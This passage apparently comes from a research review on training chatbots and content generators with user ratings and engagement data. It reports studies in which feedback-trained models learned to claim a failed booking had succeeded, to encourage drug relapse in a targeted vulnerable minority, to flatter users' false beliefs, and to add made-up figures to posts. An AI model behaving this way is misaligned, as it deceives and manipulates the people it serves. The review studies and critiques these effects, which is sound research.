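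The experiment's main weakness is that it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of the chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in results may therefore come from people disliking condemnation, which in some of these ambiguous conflicts they may not have deserved. Participants also reported whether they intended to return, but nobody recorded whether they did.

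Real ratings are consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Typical cases include Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution, declaring a partner "toxic", or writing every message a user sends in a romance. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

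Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was still above average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's moral judgement or sent its messages, because many of these conversations included expressions of regret. People seem to give bad ratings to harm they recognise, but someone who has come to believe a false theory usually doesn't recognise the harm.

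These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The users may have been rating the chatbot's warmth or its help with something else in the conversation.

The potentially harmful conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, so the mix of users and conversations behind the ratings may not be stable. The chatbot may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ratings concern potentially harmful conversations. If a better model halves the other 950 because fewer people have basic errors to complain about, the share of potentially harmful conversations rises from 5% to 9.5% even though their number stays the same.

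Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers of this kind, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of harmful answers. So a reward model can avoid the bias in raw ratings without correcting the behaviour.

### Training on the ratings

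The experiments with people show which answers earn good ratings, but not what a model would learn from those ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned language model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and model updates.

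In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran the second task with a user population in which only a small minority would. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

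A minority as small as 2% is enough because a chatbot that can tell two groups apart can give each group the answers that group rewards. If the 2% go from rejecting every answer to approving every answer, the overall approval rate rises by two percentage points. Other users notice no difference, and the new model scores better in an A/B test.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from that data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

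The size of these effects may not carry over to real people. The simulated vulnerable users had descriptions written to suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real users. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce such a strategy, even when the starting model is well behaved. The booking result depends less on vulnerable users, because almost anyone might approve of a booking that they wrongly believe has succeeded.

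### What corrections can teach

A correction can tell a developer what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't. Liu and colleagues tested whether this information helps in training. They collected answers that had led to a complaint or correction, and a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new ones, either from the original request alone or with the user's feedback as well. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. One benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and the other, WildBench, has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on one of the two collections, where higher is better:

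| Model and benchmark | Before training | New answers written without feedback | New answers written with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped on the easier benchmark but not on the harder one, WildBench, where models did better when GPT-4o-mini was not given the feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

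Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend disputed this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). They planted faults in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback that explained the fault. They repeated the test with feedback from real conversations. Another model, which saw the feedback, judged whether each new answer had addressed it.

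They also asked an AI judge which of the two new answers was better, without showing it the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the answer written with feedback fixed the fault and the other didn't, so the judge should always have chosen the answer written with feedback.

| Faults | Improving model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
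|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case, and with planted faults, even saying only that the answer was wrong helped a little. The AI judge often failed to detect the improvement, especially when the stronger model had needed feedback to make it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that an AI judge tends to overlook the same faults as the model it is judging and gives too much credit to changes of style. A developer who relied on such a judge would conclude that feedback was useless in the cases where it provided something new.

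The evidence from planted faults is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because an answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked. An answer written with the feedback in view has an advantage on that test, even if the user was mistaken. A human annotator also agreed with the AI's decisions on real conversations only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved individual answers but did not train a model on them.

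Their criticism does apply to Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model to compare answers and GPT-4 to score the benchmarks. It can't easily explain the whole result, because GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where feedback helped. Another reason may be that much feedback is personal. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is a better answer for that user, but a model trained to give it in reply to the original request would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of real corrections and complaints that an AI filter judged should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds.

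Both findings can hold because the same message can be useful for repairing an answer and misleading as a score. A correction can identify a specific fault, and a developer can check whether the fault is real and whether it matters to other users. If a user points out that a database command would delete every account, a programmer can test the command, and the result doesn't depend on how the user felt about the conversation. Total approval reflects such faults but also flattery, users' moods, the type of conversation and rating habits, so a model that maximises it can gain approval through any of these.

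Corrections still need checking because users can be wrong. A chatbot that accepted every correction would be sycophantic in another way, since it would give up a right answer as soon as someone objected. Corrections also cover only the faults that people notice. In the booking task, a user who wrongly believes that the ticket is booked gives a thumbs-up and complains only later, at the airport.

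## What happened when models were trained for audience engagement

Chatbot developers have raised engagement in live tests, but a chatbot answers one person at a time. A few teams have instead trained models on audience responses to advertisements, posts or news articles. What their results can show about virality depends mostly on whether the judges were platform users, survey respondents or a language model simulating a reader.

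### Advertisements in front of real users

Of these models, only Meta's advertisement writer had its output shown to people who didn't know they were judging it. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written texts, each with at least 2,000 views. On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate only about 57% of the time.

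Some of those errors come from chance variation in the click data rather than from the model. If one text has a true click rate of 3% and another 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the worse text will come out ahead about 30% of the time, and even a perfect judge would appear wrong in those cases. Jung and An reached 87% on headlines partly because they kept only pairs with clearly different click rates.

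A weak reward model can still guide training usefully, but only for a limited number of steps. After that, the advertisements became repetitive or irrelevant even though the reward model's score kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose which version to release by checking versions with a second reward model, trained on different data, and by asking people to compare a small sample of texts.

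The gain of 6.7% in the live test is uncertain. The analysis estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two click rates as 0.0651, with a standard error of 0.0299. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is therefore

$$e^{0.0651 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0299} - 1$$

or roughly 0.7% to 13%. This estimate adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate, budget and type of business. Simply dividing all clicks by all views gives 3.44% for the new model and 3.04% for the old one, a gain of 13%. The new model probably did better, but the test doesn't pin down by how much.

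Some of the gain may also have come from giving Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from, rather than from better writing. The tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and use up to five texts. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more variations but did not run more advertisements, and the delivery system favours the variations that perform best.

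Advertising is an easier case than virality. Facebook shows an advertisement because somebody has paid for it, so people don't have to share it for it to be seen. The test found no evidence that the new model changed the number of views, which is a large part of the result for a viral post. Clicks are also easier to learn from than shares, because each view is close to a separate trial. And the model only has to rework a message that the advertiser has already chosen, so it doesn't have to predict which topics will soon be popular.

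### Learning from old posts on Bluesky

Walter, the system for writing posts on Bluesky, was built for something much closer to virality. Krishnan and Evans score each logged post as

$$E = 9 \times \text{reposts} + 4 \times \text{replies} + \text{likes}$$

and subtract the average score of the author's recent posts with links. A post with 3 reposts, 2 replies and 10 likes scores 45. If the author usually gets 30, the corrected score is 15, and if the author usually gets 60, it is −15. An author with no posting history has a baseline of 0 and keeps the full 45, so newcomers' posts look better than they should.

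A draft's reward is calculated by multiplying its similarity to each logged post by that post's success, then taking the largest product. Walter rescales success to run from 0 for the worst post in the log to 1 for the best. Krishnan and Evans chose the largest product instead of an average because they wanted drafts to resemble the most successful similar post.

With heavy-tailed data, this rule can give one hit enormous influence. Suppose corrected scores range from −50 to 1,950. The record post has a weight of 1, while a post that beat its author's average by 150, a good result, has a weight of only 0.1. A draft with a similarity of 0.95 to the good post gets 0.095 from the match, less than the 0.3 that a draft gets for a similarity of only 0.3 to the record post. Training would therefore pull drafts towards the record post.

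The reward also favors what was popular in the past, because it doesn't depend on the date. A post that resembles an old hit scores as high as ever, while a post in a format that people have only just begun to enjoy scores low because it resembles nothing successful in the log. Krishnan and Evans mention regular retraining as a way to adapt, but adding new posts isn't enough if the old hits keep the same weight.

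Krishnan and Evans's first long training run failed for another reason. The model, a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, wrote eight drafts for each article. The drafts were varied for about 80 steps, but after about 100 steps all eight were identical and contained little more than the article's title and link. In the sample rewards they give, the average was 0.36 both early on and while the drafts were converging, so someone watching only the average would have missed the problem.

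Once the drafts were identical, training couldn't correct them. The method compares each draft's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes a draft like that one more likely. When all the rewards are equal, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Penalties for repetition and other faults had probably made the rewards equal, because together they could exceed a typical reward, which made a bland post the safest choice. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for drafts that were too similar to each other and reduced the other penalties.

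Krishnan and Evans compared a later version with the untrained model on six prompts. The share of complete responses rose from 67% to 100%, and a score for "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. They call these results qualitative observations, not statistically validated claims, and leave a full evaluation, including real engagement with published posts, to later work. Walter therefore shows that someone can build such a system from public data, but the comparison did not test whether its posts spread.

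One example also shows a fault that engagement training would not fix. The article was about DoorDash buying Deliveroo, but the post said DoorDash was "getting a big offer from Deliveroo". The untrained model had made the same mistake, and the reward included no check of the facts.

### Asking people what they would share

Two related studies showed people generated posts and asked which they would share. In *Designed to Spread*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025) began with a model that predicts whether one user will share a post after seeing it from another. They trained it on posts from X about films and the 2024 Olympics. They had no record of who followed whom, so they assumed a post could have passed between any two people who had reacted to it.

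A post's influence score is the average predicted chance that audience members will share it, calculated from the starting user who gives the highest average. Posts scored clearly higher with their actual audiences than with unrelated ones (0.79 against 0.45 for films). This check is useful, but a model could pass it largely by matching topics to people's interests.

A second model learned to raise the influence score by adjusting six features of a text, such as emotion, practical value and storytelling. GPT-4 then rewrote the text to match. The model was also rewarded for keeping the original meaning. On average, the rewritten texts had predicted influence scores 20.7% higher than the originals, compared with 14.0% when GPT-4 rewrote them without any information about the audience. The test used the 40 lowest-scoring messages out of 200, which left plenty of room for improvement.

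In the survey, 100 active X users each compared 100 pairs of texts and 100 pairs of images and chose the version they were more likely to share. They preferred the new version to the original post 62.4% of the time. The survey didn't compare the new version with an ordinary GPT-4 rewrite, so the result doesn't show how much the training for influence added.

Lei, Dang and colleagues (2026) made the more demanding comparison with this earlier method in *From Latent Influence to Language*. Their system searches for the combination of features that has the highest predicted influence while staying close to real posts, then translates those features into a written description of theme, structure, rhetoric and emotion. GPT-4o uses several such descriptions to write candidate posts, an image model illustrates them, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest score.

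The predicted gains were 16.5% for an audience interested in films and 40.7% for one interested in SpaceX, compared with 4.5% and 12.0% for the earlier method. These figures are weak evidence because the study used the same score to select the posts and to evaluate them. When Lei and colleagues dropped the feature descriptions and kept the best-scoring of several ordinary rewrites, the gains were still 8.0% and 23.8%. About half or more of the predicted improvement could therefore come from this selection alone.

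The survey provides better evidence. Fifty people who followed films on X each compared about 100 pairs of posts, one from each method, and chose the one they would be more willing to repost, comment on or share. On average they chose the new method's post 64.3% of the time, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The posts advertised services such as retirement planning, and in one example the new version compared bad planning to a film full of stressed characters. Film fans may well like that, but the approach depends on knowing who will see the post.

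Choosing between two posts also differs from sharing one, because participants had to pick a post even if they would have scrolled past both. Suppose that a rewrite raises the true share rate from 0.2% to 0.3% of views, and each share brings 100 new views. The reproduction number rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and 10,000 initial views grow to about 14,300 instead of 12,500, a gain of 14%. If each share brings 300 new views, the reproduction number rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the total quadruples from 25,000 to 100,000. The same survey preference could therefore correspond to either gain. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for changes in the audience over time.

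### *Moloch's Bargain*: readers played by a language model

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated readers to study what else changes when a model is trained to win over an audience. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

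GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers, each with a short biography. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each item, the model being trained wrote two texts, and every simulated reader explained what they thought of them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the text that most readers chose and discards the rest. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict the readers' written thoughts, in the hope that it will learn which parts of a text worked.

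After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked their texts for specific problems. The table pairs each gain with the change in harmful content for the same model and method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model and method | Gain | Problem | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
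| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
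| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% figure means that Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes. El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. As the table shows, those pairs combine results from different methods or different models.

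A relative increase can be hard to interpret without its starting point. Qwen's disinformation increased by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a serious change, but over 95% of its posts still passed the check. Llama's count fell from 80 flagged posts to 57, which is still more than Qwen's 49.

For sales, the 14.0% increase amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of them. Repeated checks of the same texts therefore differed by up to eight pitches, which is more than the increase.

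The disinformation check was also narrow, because it flagged only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The check would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers, and would flag a true figure that the model drew from elsewhere. One plausible explanation for Qwen's result is that the simulated readers favored specific details, so Qwen learned to include more of them and sometimes made them up.

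### Whether simulated readers can stand in for a platform

El and Zou partly tested their own simulation by repeating the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across both audiences, the social media task had eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The trained model won more than half of its contests in all eight, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. For Qwen trained with text feedback, disinformation rose 77.4% with the new readers, compared with 188.6% with the original ones.

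Engagement rose reliably, but the effect on disinformation depended heavily on the model and the simulated readers. Populist language rose in all eight combinations for the election task. Because changing the simulated readers can reverse a result, there is no reason to expect the 188.6% figure to carry over to a real platform.

El and Zou support such simulations by citing a study in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. But those experiments mostly measured private answers to survey questions, and El and Zou also cite work arguing that language models misrepresent human psychology and flatten differences between groups. Jung and An's headline tests are closer to measuring audience engagement, and in them the untrained Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing when asked which headline it would click.

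The simulated readers also don't use a real platform. They always see exactly two posts, and no recommender system decides whether a post appears. They can't see what their friends have shared, and they don't get tired of a style because they judge each pair as if it were the first. Real readers might know from other sources that a number is wrong, and El and Zou suggest this could reduce the problem. But few people scrolling through a feed would notice the difference between 78 and 80 deaths.

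Rewards based on real people's votes may do similar harm. *KARMA* (2026) used a reward model based on karma, the score Reddit users receive when others vote on their posts and comments. Training with this reward lowered factual ability in both of the study's tests, even when the trained model never saw Reddit text. This suggests that the reward itself caused the drop, although further training on other goals can also make a model lose some of its knowledge. The tests measured what the models knew or could answer, so they don't show that people reward invented figures.

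### Separating the side effects from the gain

If the same qualities attract readers and do harm, a developer can't have one without the other. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) tested this with 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*. GPT-4o mini rated each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive it was. Human ratings of about 1,000 articles agreed fairly well with the model's, with correlations of 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarization.

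Cheng and colleagues found that more engaging articles tended to be more polarizing, even after controlling for topic. When they asked GPT-4o mini to make the articles more engaging, the average engagement rating rose from 7.68 to 8.99 and the average polarization rating rose from 5.53 to 5.89. Articles that gained more in engagement also tended to gain more in polarization.

They then trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on pairs of rewritten articles. One version learned only to be engaging. The other learned from a weighted sum of two rewards:

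$$r = w_E\, r_E + w_P\, r_P$$

where $r_E$ is higher for more engaging text, $r_P$ is higher for less polarizing text, and both weights were 0.5. The first model produced articles that were more engaging but also more polarizing than the originals. The second made them more engaging without a significant increase in polarization.

This can work when different features of a text drive the two outcomes. Suppose a vivid opening adds 0.8 to $r_E$ and subtracts 0.1 from $r_P$, while an insult adds 0.1 to $r_E$ and subtracts 1.0 from $r_P$. A model trained only for engagement will use both. With weights of 0.5 each, the opening changes the combined reward by $0.4 - 0.05 = 0.35$ and the insult changes it by $0.05 - 0.5 = -0.45$, so a model trained on both rewards keeps the opening and drops the insult. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real articles. Their model mainly adjusted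 features such as provocative language and balance, which affected polarization more than engagement.

The separation was only partial, since putting more weight on low polarization made the articles less engaging. It also requires the developer to know which side effect to measure. El and Zou told their models to be faithful to the facts but did not reward faithfulness in training, whereas Cheng and colleagues included low polarization in the reward. That is a likely reason for the different outcomes, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

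The news study didn't use data on readers' behaviour either. GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples and supplied the ratings, and other language models and human raters judged the results. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to satisfy two kinds of judgement at once, but a newspaper would still need to find out whether people read the new articles for longer or returned to read more.

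### From a short-run gain to lasting virality

Training on an audience's responses can probably make a model's output more appealing to that audience in the short run. Real users clicked more often on Meta's advertisements, two groups of survey participants preferred the posts designed to spread, and simulated readers usually agreed. The evidence that training increases virality is much weaker. Walter and the two systems designed to write posts that spread learned partly from records of reposts, but none of these studies counted how often real people shared a trained model's posts.

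None of these studies followed an audience long enough to show whether a style loses its appeal. The survey participants and simulated readers made one-off choices, and the advertising test added up each advertiser's clicks over ten weeks. That test also compared the models while only some advertisers had the new one, so it can't show what happens once every advertiser uses it.

A gain can also shrink during a ten-week test without the total showing it. At Upworthy, the typical click rate fell by nearly half in about 15 months, or roughly 9% every ten weeks. If the style of Meta's new model had lost its appeal at that rate while the old model's style had not, the new model's lead could have fallen from 12% to 2% over the test and still averaged close to 6.7%.

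## Methods for measuring and training under change

Some methods help a developer keep up with a changing audience, and others help find a training signal that changes less. A few change the goal so the developer no longer has to predict what will spread.

### Reporting the age of the data

A developer first needs to know how quickly a reward model goes out of date. A single temporal split gives a score for only one gap between training and testing. Training several models with different cut-off dates, and scoring each on every later month, shows how the score depends on the age of the training data. Every step that learns from the data, including the choice of settings, has to use only posts from before the cut-off, or information from later posts will leak into the test.

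The reward models of Nie and colleagues dropped sharply in accuracy on the first unseen batch of static conversations, but their accuracy did not keep falling with age. It was 0.572 after 25 days and 0.575 after 97. Accuracy depended on whether a reward model had trained on any data from the new batch, so Meta had more reason to collect data after each release than on a fixed schedule.

These scores measure the loss but not its cause. Even if the decline has been slow so far, it could speed up, because a platform can change its ranking the day after the test. The test posts also predate the new model's use, so they can't reflect any changes the model itself causes.

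### Retraining on recent data

After every release, Meta's team removed near-duplicates from a sample of new conversations and matched the rest to current traffic or a chosen target. They capped each character at 3% of the sample. Quotas like these limit how much a change in the population mix can distort the training data.

The team also rebuilt the training set of example replies for each update. A suitable model wrote several replies to each recent prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team added the highest-scoring reply to the set if its score passed a threshold.

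The best evidence that recent data help is still Meta's A/B test of fresh against older prompts, which showed gains of 10.6% in engagement depth and 1.6% in breadth. Nie and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures.

Nie and colleagues attribute the gain from recent prompts to training on conversations close to the ones the model now has. Each prompt is the whole conversation so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so the recent prompts contained replies by its latest version. The older prompts might therefore have worked less well even if users and their interests had stayed the same.

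Developers who retrain also have to decide how much old data to keep. If a log grows by $n$ posts a month, and each post's weight shrinks by a factor $r$ for every month of age, the weighted log is about as informative as

$$n\,\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

posts of equal weight. Halving the weights every month leaves the equivalent of three months of data, however long the log is. Halving them every six months leaves about 17 months' worth. A short half-life follows trends more closely, but it leaves fewer posts to average out luck, which is a serious cost when the measure is as heavy-tailed as shares.

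Fresh data can't correct a proxy that was wrong from the start. When the model changes its audience, repeated retraining may settle on a stable model that isn't the best one. Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates only limits how much the chatbot changes between rounds of data.

### Testing while publishing

Even the most recent log covers only posts that people have already seen. For a new article, a publisher can test several headlines on the first readers, but news often goes stale within a day or two, and an ordinary A/B test spends part of that time showing the losing headlines. A *bandit algorithm* combines testing and publishing by gradually showing the better headlines to more readers. It starts with no information, so it also wastes some early views on weaker headlines.

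Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, gave the bandit a head start from a language model. They used 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests and trained Llama-3-8B on 70% of them to predict click rates. On the articles kept for testing, it picked the best headline 46.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for guessing. That is useful but often wrong. (People who answered a survey did no better than guessing, even on pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates.)

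The combined algorithm has five steps:

1. The language model predicts a click rate $\hat p$ for each headline.
2. The algorithm treats this prediction as if it came from $m$ earlier views. Ye and colleagues set $m$ to 1,000 after trying several values on separate data, so a prediction of 2% counts as 20 clicks in 1,000 views.
3. Before each new view, it calculates two optimistic estimates of every headline's click rate:

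$$U_1 = \frac{c}{n} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}} \qquad\qquad U_2 = \frac{c + m\hat p}{n + m} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n + m}}$$

4. It takes the smaller of the two estimates for each headline, and shows the headline for which this number is largest.
5. It records whether the visitor clicked and returns to step 3.

Here $c$ and $n$ are the headline's real clicks and views, $t$ is the total views across all headlines, and $\alpha$ is 0.08. The square root is larger for a headline with few views, so the algorithm keeps showing a headline until there is enough evidence against it.

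Taking the smaller estimate protects against predictions that are too high. Suppose two headlines each have 1,000 views. The first had a predicted click rate of 3% but got 10 clicks, and the second had a predicted click rate of 2% and got 20. $U_2$ is about 2.5% for both, because each has 40 clicks in 2,000 views, counting both real and imaginary ones. $U_1$, which ignores the prediction, is 1.7% for the first and 2.7% for the second. The smaller values are 1.7% and 2.5%, so the algorithm shows the second headline.

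In simulations, Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with an A/B test on the first 20% of views, a bandit without predictions, and the predictions alone. The table shows LOLA's gain in clicks over each.

| Average views per headline | Over the A/B test | Over the bandit alone | Over the predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
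| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The predictions help most when there is little traffic, and real clicks become more valuable as traffic grows. Using two estimates instead of one matters much less, since a version with only $U_2$ did 0.7% better than LOLA at 50 views per headline and about 0.5% worse at 1,000.

Ye and colleagues simulated the clicks in this comparison, generating them at random and treating each headline's measured click rate as its true rate. The headlines averaged about 3,600 views and a click rate of 1.35%, so a measured rate is typically off by about 14% of its value. Such errors make headlines look more different than they are, which probably exaggerates the benefit of testing.

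They also split the tests at random rather than by date. In a separate check, their models detected no significant change in readers' preferences between 2013 and 2015. For later periods, they advise publishers who worry about changing preferences to retrain often on up-to-date data.

LOLA assumes that a headline's click rate stays constant during the test, which can distort its estimates within a single day. For example, two equally good headlines might both get clicks from 1% of viewers in the morning and 2% in the evening. If the first gets 900 of its 1,000 views in the morning and the second gets 900 of its 1,000 in the evening, their measured rates will be 1.1% and 1.9%. An A/B test that splits the traffic evenly throughout avoids this error. Shares would be harder to use than clicks, partly because many may arrive after the story has gone stale.

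### Features meant to outlast a trend

Developers would need to do less testing if a model could learn from features whose appeal lasts. In *Anchoring Trends*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find such features by grouping about 6,000 TikTok videos from 4,500 users by similarity. They converted each video's text, images and sound, along with facts about the user and the post, into lists of numbers, then sorted the videos into 300 clusters by each type of data.

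Each video then received the mean and variance of its clusters' popularity, along with the number of videos in those clusters. Language models also described the clusters in general terms, such as their theme, and GPT-4o gave each cluster a personality type. The prediction model used these statistics and descriptions together with the original data.

| Information used | Average percentage error |
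|---|---|
| Original data only | 27.2% |
| With cluster labels | 26.5% |
| With cluster statistics as well | 22.5% |
| With general descriptions as well | 22.3% |

The general descriptions were meant to capture what outlasts a trend, but they contributed less than a twentieth of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues added them, the fraction of variance explained fell slightly, from 0.554 to 0.537. Most of the improvement came from information about how popular similar videos had been.

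These tests also don't measure drift. Lee and colleagues split the data into five parts so that no user appeared in both the training and the test data. This stops the model from relying on creators from the training data, but it doesn't separate the dates, so a video from June could help predict one from May. The split tests generalisation to new users, although they present it as a test of generalisation over time. In a 2025 prediction competition, their error was 17.5% on the public test set and 19.6% on the private one. They don't report whether the private set was more recent.

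The cluster averages record past popularity, so they may also go out of date. One could test this directly by calculating the averages from videos posted before a cut-off date, predicting the popularity of later videos, and checking whether the model's accuracy falls less with the cluster features than without them.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

The meaning of an engagement signal can also change. Milli, Belli and Hardt pointed out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) that a video view presumably became weaker evidence of interest once Twitter began to play videos automatically. A developer who weights clicks, replies and views by hand would have to keep revising the weights.

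An alternative approach treats value as a *latent variable*, which nobody observes directly but which influences what people do. The developer chooses one trusted signal, the *anchor*, and states how likely an item is to have value when the anchor occurs. The method then estimates from the data how strongly every other action indicates value.

Milli and colleagues tried this on Twitter's automatically selected notifications, using data on millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A simplified version shows how one signal can calibrate the others. Let $a$ be the chance that a user presses the button on a notification without value. If nothing else affects the button, then for any other action $B$

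$$\Pr(\text{value} \mid B) = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{button} \mid B)}{a}$$

Milli and colleagues started by assuming that half of the notifications had value. If users press the button on 1% of all notifications, then $a$, the rate at which they press it on notifications without value, is 2%. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications that lead to a reply, a fifth of those notifications had no value, so a notification that leads to a reply has value with a probability of 80%.

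The full method allows other actions to affect the button, but it makes three assumptions. Whatever else a user has done, the chance of pressing the button must depend on value. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other recorded actions. Once someone has pressed it, the actions that made this more likely must provide no further information about value. Milli and colleagues also needed to estimate how value affects clicking and opening, so they compared algorithmically chosen notifications with randomly sent ones, which they assumed had no value. They describe this step as a rough heuristic.

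The results depended heavily on the assumed links between actions. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. In one version that left out this link, the estimated probability that a click indicated value was only 32%, below the initial 50%. After Milli and colleagues added the link, the estimate was 65% for a click and 93% for a reply.

The researchers revised the model because its earlier figures looked wrong, so the more sensible new figures are weak evidence that the final version measures value. They reported no engagement results because value is supposed to differ from engagement. They suggest further checks, such as comparing the estimates with survey answers and seeing whether more users complain or leave.

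Three days of data can't show whether the method works under drift. In principle, a developer can re-estimate the model regularly, but Milli and colleagues note that this requires the anchor and the assumed links to stay the same. A uniform change in the anchor would do little harm. If Twitter moved the button and everyone pressed it half as often, $a$ would fall to 1% and the rate among replies to 0.2%, so a reply would still indicate value with 80% probability.

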